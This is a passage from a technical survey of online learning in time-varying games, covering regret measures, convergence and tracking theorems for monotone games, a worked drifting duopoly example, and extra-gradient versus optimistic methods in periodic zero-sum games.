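Low dynamic regret is more informative. If every player has it, in most rounds nobody could have gained much by deviating, which is nearly the definition of an equilibrium. In the K = 6 duopoly, as long as capacity doesn't bind, the firms' combined dynamic regret in a round is between 1/4 and 9/4 times their squared distance from equilibrium.

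Players can't easily secure low dynamic regret. A single player can if their best action moves slowly enough, but in a game, each player's payoff function also changes whenever the others change their actions, even if the game itself is fixed. If the others use steps of size t^(−p), this variation can add up to about T^(1−p). The single-player bound on dynamic regret then becomes T^(1+p), which is weaker than the trivial bound of order T. Duvocelle and colleagues also cite a 2003 result by Hart and Mas-Colell that learning rules in which no player uses the others' payoffs do not lead to Nash equilibrium in general, and therefore assume monotonicity in their own theorems.

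### Games that settle down

The first theorem covers games that converge to a limit. Let R_t add up, over the players, the largest difference between each player's marginal payoffs in round t and in the limit game. R_t goes to zero exactly when the gradient distance between the two games does. If the limit game is strictly monotone, the players' actions converge to its unique equilibrium with probability 1, provided that the readings are unbiased with bounded variance and the steps satisfy

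Σγ_t = ∞, Σγ_t² < ∞ and Σγ_t·R_t < ∞.

The first two conditions are the usual ones for fixed games. The third is new, and limits the total effect of the differences between each round's game and the limit game. The proof tracks the same kind of energy function as in a fixed game. The changing game adds at most a constant times γ_t·R_t to the energy in each round, so the energy still converges. It can't converge to a positive value, because the pull toward equilibrium would then add up to infinity.

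Suppose the games approach their limit at the rate t^(−r) and the steps are t^(−p). The conditions hold if p is at most 1 and greater than both 1/2 and 1 − r. Steps of 1/t therefore work for every positive r, so the players don't need to know how fast the game settles. Steps of 1/(t·log t) work even if the game settles as slowly as a small power of 1/log t.

For projected gradient steps and a strongly monotone limit, a short calculation removes the third condition. Let a_t be the expected squared distance from the limit's equilibrium, D the diameter of the action space and S² a bound on the mean square of the readings. Then

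a_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 2αγ_t)·a_t + 2γ_t·D·R_t + γ_t²·S².

If γ_t and R_t both go to zero and the steps sum to infinity, a_t also goes to zero, however slowly the game settles, and the convergence is in mean square.

With payoff-only feedback, players estimate their marginal payoffs by probing, as in the K = 3 duopoly. If the probes shrink like t^(−q), the players converge with probability 1 as long as p also exceeds both 1 − q and 1/2 + q. Choosing q = 1/4 allows the widest range of p, which must then be more than 3/4.

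### Games that never settle

When the games don't converge, the second theorem bounds the players' tracking error by how far the equilibrium travels,

V(T) = Σ_t ‖x*_{t+1} − x*_t‖.

The theorem assumes that every stage game is strongly monotone with the same constant α. By the ε/α bound, V(T) is then at most the sum of the gradient distances between successive games, divided by α. The regularizer's slope must also be bounded, which admits the Euclidean penalty but not the entropy one. With unbiased readings of bounded variance and steps of t^(−p), for p between 0 and 1, the expected tracking error is at most of order

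T^(−p) + T^(2p−1)·V(T).

If V(T) grows like T^r with r < 1, the best choice is p = (1 − r)/3, and the tracking error shrinks like T^(−(1−r)/3). Players who don't know r can use steps of 1/log t, which make the tracking error vanish for every r below 1, though more slowly.

The proof divides the T rounds into batches and compares play in each batch with the equilibrium of the batch's first game. Strong monotonicity bounds the squared distance from equilibrium by two terms. The first is the players' regret against the first game's equilibrium, which mirror descent keeps low, and the second is proportional to the batch length times the distance the equilibrium moves within the batch. Longer batches shrink the first term but increase the second, and a batch length of T^(2p) balances them.

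Duvocelle and colleagues call this rate optimal, but they base that claim on a lower bound for payoffs assumed only to be concave. For strongly concave payoffs, the corresponding lower bound on a single player's total regret is of order √(T·V(T)), where V(T) measures variation in the payoffs. Duvocelle and colleagues doubt that a similar improvement is possible for strongly monotone games in general.

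For projected gradient steps, a more direct argument does improve the rate. With a constant step γ, each step shrinks the expected squared distance from the current equilibrium by a factor of 1 − 2αγ and adds at most γ²S². The equilibrium then moves, which changes the squared distance by at most 2D‖x*_{t+1} − x*_t‖. Adding this up over T rounds gives

tracking error ≤ (D² + 2D·V(T))/(2αγT) + γS²/(2α).

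If the step is of order T^(−(1−r)/2), both terms are too. The argument also works for payoff-only feedback, where the probes add bias and noise. The last column of the table shows how many times more rounds the players need to halve the bound when r = 1/2.

| Feedback | Bound on the tracking error | Rounds to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy gradients, second theorem | T^(−(1−r)/3) | 64 times as many |
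| Noisy gradients, direct argument | T^(−(1−r)/2) | 16 times as many |
| Payoffs only, second theorem | T^(−(1−r)/5) | 1,024 times as many |
| Payoffs only, direct argument | T^(−(1−r)/4) | 256 times as many |

*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* (2024) extends the payoff-only results to games that are monotone but not strongly monotone. It gives a convergence rate for the players' latest actions when the games settle, and its rate for games that keep changing improves on Duvocelle and colleagues' rate.

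V(T) is the same whether the equilibrium jumps to a new position or drifts there slowly. Suppose the equilibrium output of each firm in the duopoly rises from 4 to 6, and the firms use a step of 0.1 without noise. If demand jumps, their squared distances from equilibrium add up to about 15.7 before they catch up. If the same rise takes 67 rounds, the total is only about 1.3. The bounds have to allow for jumps, so they overestimate the error under steady drift.

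### The drifting duopoly

Steady drift also falls outside the theorems, since V(T) then grows in proportion to T. In the duopoly we can solve it exactly. Let K = 6 and let demand rise by 3δ each round, so that each firm's equilibrium output rises by δ. If both firms start with the same output and follow their marginal profits without noise, their error e_t, which is output minus equilibrium output, follows

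e_{t+1} = (1 − 3γ)·e_t − δ.

The lag |e| settles where the correction 3γ·|e| equals the drift δ, so each firm trails its equilibrium output by δ/(3γ). With δ = 0.03 and γ = 0.1, the lag is 0.1 units. It lasts until equilibrium output reaches the capacity of 6, which takes about 67 rounds from an output of 4.

The lag raises profits while demand is growing, because both firms produce less than they would in equilibrium. At a demand of 13 they earn 16.38 each instead of 16. If demand falls at the same rate, they each produce 0.1 more than in equilibrium and earn 15.58. The firms lag further behind when changes favour one of them over the other. If cost changes raise firm 1's equilibrium output by δ per round and lower firm 2's by δ, each firm's output is δ/γ, or 0.3 units, away from its equilibrium.

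Without noise, the firms could shorten the lag by taking larger steps. Noise makes that costly, because the spread around the equilibrium grows with γ. For small steps, if each firm's readings have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the mean squared distance from the moving equilibrium is approximately

2δ²/(9γ²) + 2γσ²/3.

The first term comes from the lag and the second from the noise. The sum is smallest when γ³ = 2δ²/(3σ²), so if demand drifts an eighth as fast, the best step is a quarter as large. The exact values for δ = 0.03 and σ = 1 are as follows.

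| Step size γ | Lag per firm | Spread due to noise | Typical distance from the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The best step is about 0.08, but any step between 0.06 and 0.12 does almost as well. To find the best step, the firms would have to know how fast demand is drifting and how noisy their readings are.

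Steps of 1/t, the safest choice when games settle, do badly here. From the fourth round on, the lag is exactly δt/4, so it reaches 0.45 after 60 rounds and would keep growing if capacity allowed. Duvocelle and colleagues leave open whether one rule can do well in both kinds of game when the players don't know in advance which kind they are in.

Firms with better information can follow the equilibrium more closely. *Convergence Analysis of the Best Response Algorithm for Time-Varying Games* (2023) proves that the tracking error also depends on V(T) when players repeatedly play best replies, if their own actions affect their marginal payoffs strongly enough compared with the others' actions. If each firm in the duopoly knows last round's demand and its rival's last output and produces the best reply to them, the lag is 2δ/3, or 0.02 units. This is a fifth of the lag from gradient steps with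 γ = 0.1.

### A corner that stays put while the game changes

When demand alternates between 11 and 15 and K = 6, gradient steps do worse than keeping output constant. With γ = 0.1 and no noise, each firm's output swings between 3.88 and 4.12, and it is always high when the equilibrium is low because the firms are responding to the previous round. Each firm is 0.78 units from its equilibrium output in every round, compared with 0.67 if it always produced 4.

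With K = 3, the same changes in demand stay within the corner's margin, so (3, 3) is the equilibrium in every round.

The general version follows from the definition of the margin. Let x* be a strategically robust equilibrium of a base game, with margin m, and suppose every stage game is within gradient distance d < m of the base game. Then x* is an equilibrium of every stage game, so players at x* don't need to adjust as the game changes. The stage games don't have to be monotone or converge, and the changes between them can add up to any total.

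We still need to check that learning players reach x*. Lotidis and colleagues prove convergence of FTRL only for a fixed game. The derivation below adapts their proof to this case, and they do not state the result as a theorem.

1. As before, choose finitely many directions z, each of length 1, that together cover all the feasible ones. If they stay close enough to the feasible directions, ⟨v(x*), z⟩ is at most −m′ for each of them, for some m′ between d and m.
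2. Since v is continuous, ⟨v(x), z⟩ is at most −m″ for every x near x*, where m″ is slightly smaller than m′ but still greater than d.
3. A stage game's gradient differs from v by at most d, so near x*

⟨v_t(x), z⟩ ≤ ⟨v(x), z⟩ + ‖v_t(x) − v(x)‖ ≤ −(m″ − d).

The constant c = m″ − d is positive and the same in every round, so the rest of the original proof carries over as long as the errors have zero mean given the past and their size has a single bound that holds in every round. For any δ > 0 and any regularizer, players who start near x* and use a small enough constant step therefore converge to x* with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds even if the stage games depend on the players' past actions.

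Payoff-only feedback requires two more conditions. The marginal payoffs must vary smoothly at a rate that doesn't grow over time, which keeps the bias of the estimates small, and the payoffs themselves must stay bounded. The bound is needed because a firm that estimates its marginal profit from its total profit also divides any subsidy it receives by the probe size. If the firm receives the subsidy whatever it produces, the subsidy doesn't affect gradient distance, but an ever-growing one would make the estimates ever noisier without changing the equilibrium.

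FTRL can also withstand occasional games outside the margin, because its actions depend on the accumulated score. Suppose demand is 13 except in every tenth round, when it is 8. Marginal profit at capacity is 3 in nine rounds and −2 in the tenth, so it averages 2.5. Firms with a high enough score produce 3 units even when demand is 8, although the equilibrium output in that round is 2.33.

The same memory delays adjustment if the game drifts out of the margin for good. Suppose both firms start at capacity with a score of 3, using the Euclidean penalty and γ = 0.1, and demand falls from 13 by 0.01 per round. Producing at capacity stops being an equilibrium after 300 rounds, when demand drops below 10. The score is 48 by then and takes another 300 rounds to fall back to 3, so the firms start to cut output only after 600 rounds, when the equilibrium has already fallen to 2. Projected gradient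 ascent would start cutting output after 300 rounds and then lag the equilibrium by only about 0.01 units.

### Games with a shared state

So far, one round's actions have had no effect on the next round's game except through the players' learning. In many applications they change a shared state, such as the stock of unsold goods in a market. Barakat, Lazarsfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances*, study a state s that evolves according to

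s_{t+1} = A·s_t + B_1·u_{1,t} + … + B_N·u_{N,t} + w_t,

where u_{i,t} is player i's action, A and the B_i are fixed matrices, and w_t is a bounded disturbance that can be chosen to do as much harm as possible. Each player has their own convex cost, which can change every round. They start with a control rule that keeps the undisturbed system stable, and learn by gradient steps how to correct for recent disturbances.

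A different policy would have led to different states, so computing regret here means recomputing the whole path of the state under the best fixed policy, with the other players' actions unchanged. Barakat and colleagues prove that each player's regret over T rounds is, up to logarithmic factors, of order N²√T if players see only the state, and N√T if they also see the combined effect of the others' actions on it. No method can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

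These are static guarantees for individual players, with the same limits as static regret in other settings. Barakat and colleagues bound the average equilibrium gap only when all players have identical costs, which makes each round's game a potential game and excludes competing firms. The bound depends on how much the costs and disturbances vary over time.

### Payoffs that are not concave

Without concavity, a player may be unable to find the best action even in a single round, so comparing payoffs with the best available is impractical. Hallak (2026), in *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization*, measures instead how far each action is from satisfying the first-order condition. In the simplest case, a player's "local regret" is

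Σ_t ‖x_t − Π(x_t + η·∇u_t(x_t))‖/η,

where η is a fixed step size. Each term is the distance that one projected gradient step would move the player, divided by η, and is zero exactly when x_t satisfies the first-order condition. For concave payoffs, low local regret implies low dynamic regret.

Earlier versions of local regret averaged the payoff functions of recent rounds, which can hide large errors. Suppose a player chooses from [−1, 1] and the payoff alternates between x and −x. The average over an even number of rounds is zero everywhere, so a player who always chooses 0 appears to have no regret, even though they earn 1 less than the best action in every round.

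Hallak proves that if nothing limits how the payoffs change, an adversary who sees each action before choosing the payoff function can keep the local regret per round above a fixed level. The results therefore need a bound on the total change in the payoff gradients from round to round. If this bound grows like T^β with β < 1, a player who takes one gradient step per round has local regret of order T^((1+β)/2). A player who repeats the step until the first-order condition nearly holds can reduce this to order T^β, but needs many more gradient evaluations.

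For a fixed game with K players, these bounds imply that in at least one of the first T rounds the players' combined violation of the first-order condition is at most of order K·T^((β−1)/2), or K·T^(β−1) with repeated steps. Hallak states this for players whose payoffs share a common smooth part, but the argument applies to each player separately and doesn't need that shared part. It also extends to a changing game if the gradient distances between successive games add up to at most order T^β.

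The result is much weaker than the tracking theorems for strongly monotone games. It concerns only the best round, and a point that satisfies the first-order condition may not be an equilibrium. It also assumes that the total distance the players themselves travel grows no faster than T^β. This assumption restricts the path the players take while learning rather than the game itself, and it fails when players cycle at a constant speed, as they can in zero-sum games.

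## Zero-sum games with changing payoffs

Players can track a moving equilibrium when strong monotonicity pulls them toward it, but many zero-sum games are not strongly monotone. The simplest example is the bilinear game in which player 1 chooses a real number x to minimize xy and player 2 chooses a real number y to maximize it. Its only equilibrium is (0, 0).

### The spiral

If both players take simultaneous gradient steps of size γ, then

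x_{t+1} = x_t − γy_t and y_{t+1} = y_t + γx_t.

Each round multiplies the players' distance from equilibrium by √(1 + γ²). With γ = 0.1, they circle the equilibrium about once every 63 rounds, and their distance from it doubles in about 139 rounds.

A smaller constant step only slows the spiral. With steps of 1/n, the distance grows by a factor of about 1.92 in total, and the players keep circling at that distance ever more slowly. So the shrinking steps that let the K = 6 duopoly settle don't make the players settle here.

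In a fixed zero-sum game, the average of the players' past strategies approaches equilibrium if both players have low static regret. But *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly want the strategies themselves to converge, which matters more in applications.

### Looking one step ahead

The players spiral outward because each reacts to the other's current action, which is out of date by the time both have moved. If they could instead use the gradients at the profile they were about to reach, each step would divide the distance to the equilibrium by √(1 + γ²). Two methods approximate this update.

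The extra-gradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, then returns to the starting point and uses that gradient for the real step. From (1, 0) with γ = 0.1, a plain gradient step leads to (1, 0.1), which is slightly further from the equilibrium. Extra-gradient uses (1, 0.1) only as the trial point. Since y is positive there, player 1 reduces x, and the real step ends at (0.99, 0.1), which is closer to the equilibrium than (1, 0). Each round multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by √(1 − γ² + γ⁴), so with γ = 0.1 the distance halves in about 139 rounds.

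The optimistic method forecasts the next gradient by assuming that it will change as much as it did last time. The forecast is twice the current gradient minus the previous one:

x_{t+1} = x_t − 2γy_t + γy_{t−1} and y_{t+1} = y_t + 2γx_t − γx_{t−1}.

The distance halves in about 137 rounds. Optimism needs only one new reading per round, while extra-gradient needs two.

Neither method works well with noisy readings. If every reading has an independent error with variance σ², each round of extra-gradient reduces the squared distance to equilibrium by a fraction of about γ², while the errors add about 2γ²σ². These effects balance at a squared distance of about 2σ², whatever the step size. With σ = 1, the players are typically 1.4 from equilibrium, compared with 0.27 in the K = 6 duopoly with γ = 0.1.

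### Bounds on the equilibrium gap

*On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2023) studies optimistic players whose payoff in round t is xᵀA_t y, where x and y are now vectors from compact convex sets and the matrix A_t can change every round. The paper measures success by the equilibrium gap, the most either player could have gained by deviating in round t.

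Analyzing zero-sum games with changing payoffs requires a measure of how much the games change. The total distance the equilibrium moves can be misleading. Suppose player 1 chooses x from [−1, 1] and receives 0.001x in odd rounds and −0.001x in even rounds, whatever player 2 does. Player 1's equilibrium action alternates between 1 and −1, moving 198 units in 100 rounds, but always choosing 0 would fall only 0.001 short of the best payoff in each round.

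Anagnostides and colleagues therefore let the reference path run through approximate equilibria. Their first measure, V_ε, is the smallest possible value of

(distance travelled by the path) + C·(sum of its equilibrium gaps),

where C is a constant. In the example it is at most 0.1·C. Their second measure, V_A, adds up the squared changes in the payoff matrix, ‖A_{t+1} − A_t‖², so many small changes count for much less than one large one.

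If both players use the optimistic method with a step of 1/(4L), where L is the largest norm of any of the matrices, then

Σ_t (equilibrium gap in round t)² is at most of order 1 + V_ε + V_A.

The average gap over T rounds is therefore at most of order √((1 + V_ε + V_A)/T). It goes to zero if V_ε and V_A both grow more slowly than T, and for a fixed game the bound is of order 1/√T. The players need to know L but not V_ε or V_A. They must observe their gradients without noise, and the bound still allows large gaps in a few rounds.

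The proof compares the players with an equilibrium (x*, y*) of the current game. Player 1's regret against x* and player 2's regret against y* add up to

f(x_t, y*) − f(x*, y_t),

where f is the payoff that player 1 minimizes. This is never negative, because at an equilibrium f(x_t, y*) ≥ f(x*, y*) ≥ f(x*, y_t). For optimistic players, the known upper bound on the sum of these regrets contains a negative term that grows with the players' squared movements. Since the sum can't be negative, the players can't move much in total. A player with a lot to gain from deviating would take a large step, so the gaps must be small in most rounds.

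Such guarantees depend on the zero-sum structure. Anagnostides and colleagues show that optimistic methods keep each player's dynamic regret to order √T in a fixed zero-sum game. They also show that, under a standard assumption about the hardness of computing equilibria, no polynomial-time method can make the players' combined dynamic regret grow more slowly than T in general two-player games.

### When the payoffs are curved

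The bound improves if each f is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y with constant μ, which makes the game strongly monotone with α = μ. Anagnostides and colleagues also assume that each game lasts for several rounds before it changes; sixteen are enough if μ and the smoothness constant of the payoffs are both 1. Under these assumptions, the sum of squared gaps is at most of order 1 plus the sum of squared distances between successive equilibria plus the sum of squared changes in the gradients.

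If the equilibrium moves by 0.01 a hundred times, the moves add up to 1, but their squares add up to only 0.01. A small move changes the players' squared distance from the equilibrium by up to about twice the size of the move times their current distance. Repeating each game gives the players time to get close before the equilibrium moves again, so this change is small.

Curvature also makes static regret informative in a fixed game, because it implies

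f(x_t, y*) − f(x*, y_t) ≥ (μ/2)·(squared distance from equilibrium).

Players with low regret must therefore be close to equilibrium in most rounds, whatever algorithm they use. In the game xy, however, the left side is zero at every profile, so low regret does not imply that players are close to equilibrium.

### Games that alternate

If payoffs change quickly, optimistic players can move away from an equilibrium that stays fixed. In *On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games*, Feng, Fu and colleagues (2023) study periodic games with payoff xᵀA_t y and unbounded actions, where the origin is an equilibrium in every round. They prove that extra-gradient with small enough steps converges exponentially fast to the games' shared equilibria. They also give a game with period two in which optimistic players diverge from some starting points, whatever their step size.

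After a change of variables, their example is a game whose payoff is xy in odd rounds and −xy in even ones. Suppose the players are at (1, 0) in an even round and in the odd round that follows. Player 2's gradient goes from −1 to 1, so the optimistic forecast is 2·1 − (−1) = 3. The gradient in the next round will be close to −1, so the forecast has the wrong sign. Player 2 moves to 0.3, whereas an ordinary gradient step would have moved it to 0.1.

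We can follow the errors over a full period. The optimistic players' distance from equilibrium is multiplied every two rounds by the larger root of

λ² − (1 + 4γ²)λ + γ² = 0,

which is about 1 + 3γ² and always exceeds 1. Plain gradient steps multiply the distance by 1 + γ² over the same two rounds, so optimism makes the divergence about three times as fast. Extra-gradient doesn't have this problem because it takes both readings from the same game, and each round brings the players closer whatever the sign. With γ = 0.1:

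| Method | Payoff always xy | Payoff alternates between xy and −xy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | doubles in 139 rounds | doubles in 139 rounds |
| Optimistic | halves in 137 rounds | doubles in 46 rounds |
| Extra-gradient | halves in 139 rounds | halves in 139 rounds |

The result depends on when the payoff changes. If each sign lasts several rounds, optimistic players move away from the equilibrium at every switch and toward it in between. With γ = 0.1, they diverge if each sign lasts four rounds or fewer and converge if it lasts five or more, though with five their distance from the equilibrium takes about 700 rounds to halve. Extra-gradient also diverges if the payoff changes between its trial reading and its real one, with the distance doubling in about 94 rounds. A commuter who gets one reading a day can't take both from the same game, so extra-gradient's advantage may not be available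 in practice.

The bound from Anagnostides and colleagues is consistent with this result. In the alternating game the equilibrium stays the same, but the payoff matrix changes by 2 every round, so V_A grows by 4 per round and the bound gives no useful guarantee.

Feng and colleagues also consider games with payoff matrix A + B_t, where B_t shrinks to zero. Extra-gradient players approach the equilibria of the limit game if their steps are small enough. For optimistic players, the proof of convergence requires the sizes of B_t to have a finite sum, which holds if they shrink like t^(−1.1) but not like 1/t. If A is invertible, as in the game xy, optimistic play converges however slowly B_t shrinks. Feng and colleagues leave open whether the finite-sum condition is necessary when A is not invertible.

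The two methods differ in the same way when players choose probabilities. Feng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Last-iterate Convergence Separation between Extra-gradient and Optimism in Constrained Periodic Games*, use versions of both methods based on the entropy penalty. In their example, each player has two actions and the payoffs change sign every round, so playing each action half the time is always an equilibrium. Optimistic players who start anywhere else end up at the edge of the strategy space. If their steps are small enough, extra-gradient players converge whenever the games in a period share exactly one equilibrium and it gives every action positive probability.

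### When the equilibrium moves as well

The games in a period may have no equilibrium in common. Feng, Li and colleagues simulated a repeating cycle of three games, two versions of rock-paper-scissors and a third game with a different equilibrium. Extra-gradient players settled into a cycle of three strategy profiles, none of them an equilibrium of any of the games. Optimistic players again moved to the edge of the strategy space.

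*Synchronization in Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games Triggers Divergence from Nash Equilibrium* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2024) shows that when learning has no pull toward equilibrium, even small movements of the equilibrium can add up and drive play away from it. In its version of matching pennies, the prize for matching on heads varies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the prize for matching on tails moves in the opposite direction. The equilibrium probability of heads therefore moves only between 0.475 and 0.525.

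When payoffs are fixed, players who continuously follow their gradients circle the equilibrium at a constant frequency. If the payoffs vary at that frequency, the players' distance from the average equilibrium grows by about 0.11 per cycle until they reach the edge of the strategy space. At other frequencies, they follow complicated paths that stay within bounds, and their average strategies converge to the average equilibrium.

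Players' average strategies can fail to converge to the equilibrium even if the equilibrium never moves. Suppose players follow their gradients continuously and the payoff is xy for one unit of time, −xy for the next, and so on. They move back and forth along an arc of a circle around (0, 0), so their average position never approaches (0, 0). Their average payoff does approach zero, the equilibrium payoff, because what they gain or lose in one direction cancels on the way back. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that average payoffs converge in this way for a broad class of learning rules in periodic finite games, and that average strategies may not.

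### Giving recent rounds more weight

Several measures of regret for changing zero-sum games can be low even when players are far from equilibrium. One compares the total payoff over all rounds with the total at each round's equilibrium. In the game with payoff xy, players who stay at (5, 0) have no regret by this measure, because the payoff there is zero, as it is at the equilibrium (0, 0). Vyas and Bullins (2026), in *Online Min-Max Optimization*, observe that low regret by a static version of this measure is incompatible with low regret for each individual player, even when payoffs are strongly curved.

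Averages can also hide large errors that never stop. If players are at equilibrium except in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, their average error still goes to zero. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a regret that fades with time:

Σ_t ρ^(T−t)·[f_t(x_t, y*_t) − f_t(x*_t, y_t)],

where (x*_t, y*_t) is the equilibrium in round t and the forgetting factor ρ is between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5, the current round has weight 1, the one before it 1/2, and the one before that 1/4. No term is negative, so if the sum goes to zero, the current round's term does too. *Discounted Online Convex Optimization* (2025) traces this kind of discounting for a single learner to Freund and Hsu (2008).

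In the game xy, however, every term of this regret is zero wherever the players are, so the regret stays at zero while they spiral outward. Liu and colleagues assume that payoffs are strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, so a small term implies that the players are close to equilibrium. They also assume that readings are exact and that the equilibria stay inside the action sets. They give conditions under which the regret goes to zero for three algorithms.

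| Algorithm | What it uses in each round | What must shrink to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient steps | each player's gradient | the equilibrium's movement per round |
| Frank–Wolfe steps | each player's gradient and the feasible point it favours most | the equilibrium's movement and the change in payoffs per round |
| Finite differences | payoffs at two nearby points for each coordinate | the equilibrium's movement per round and the error in the estimated gradients |

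Frank–Wolfe steps move each player part of the way toward the feasible point that maximises the linear approximation of their payoff. This avoids projections, which can require a lot of computation when the action set is complicated. But the step size depends on both players' gradients, and the guarantee requires that each player's gradient not depend too strongly on the other's action.

These conditions allow the equilibrium to move any total distance, as long as it moves less and less per round. For example, if it moves by 1/√t in round t, the total distance grows without bound, but players using projected gradient steps still catch up with it. If it drifts at a constant speed, the bounds level off above zero, which matches the constant lag in the drifting duopoly.

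In Liu and colleagues' numerical example, the payoff is

(x − 1)²/2 + (x − 1)y/10 − y²/2

for the first 50 rounds. In the remaining rounds x + 1 replaces x − 1, so the equilibrium jumps from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). With a step size of 1, projected gradient steps bring the players within 0.2 of the new equilibrium after one round and within 0.02 after two. Liu and colleagues compare this with a "follow the leader" rule, under which players choose the equilibrium of the sum of all past games. After 100 rounds that rule has only reached x = 0, halfway between the old equilibrium and the new one. With ρ = 0.5, its forgetting-factor regret is then about 1.02, while that of projected gradient steps is practically zero.
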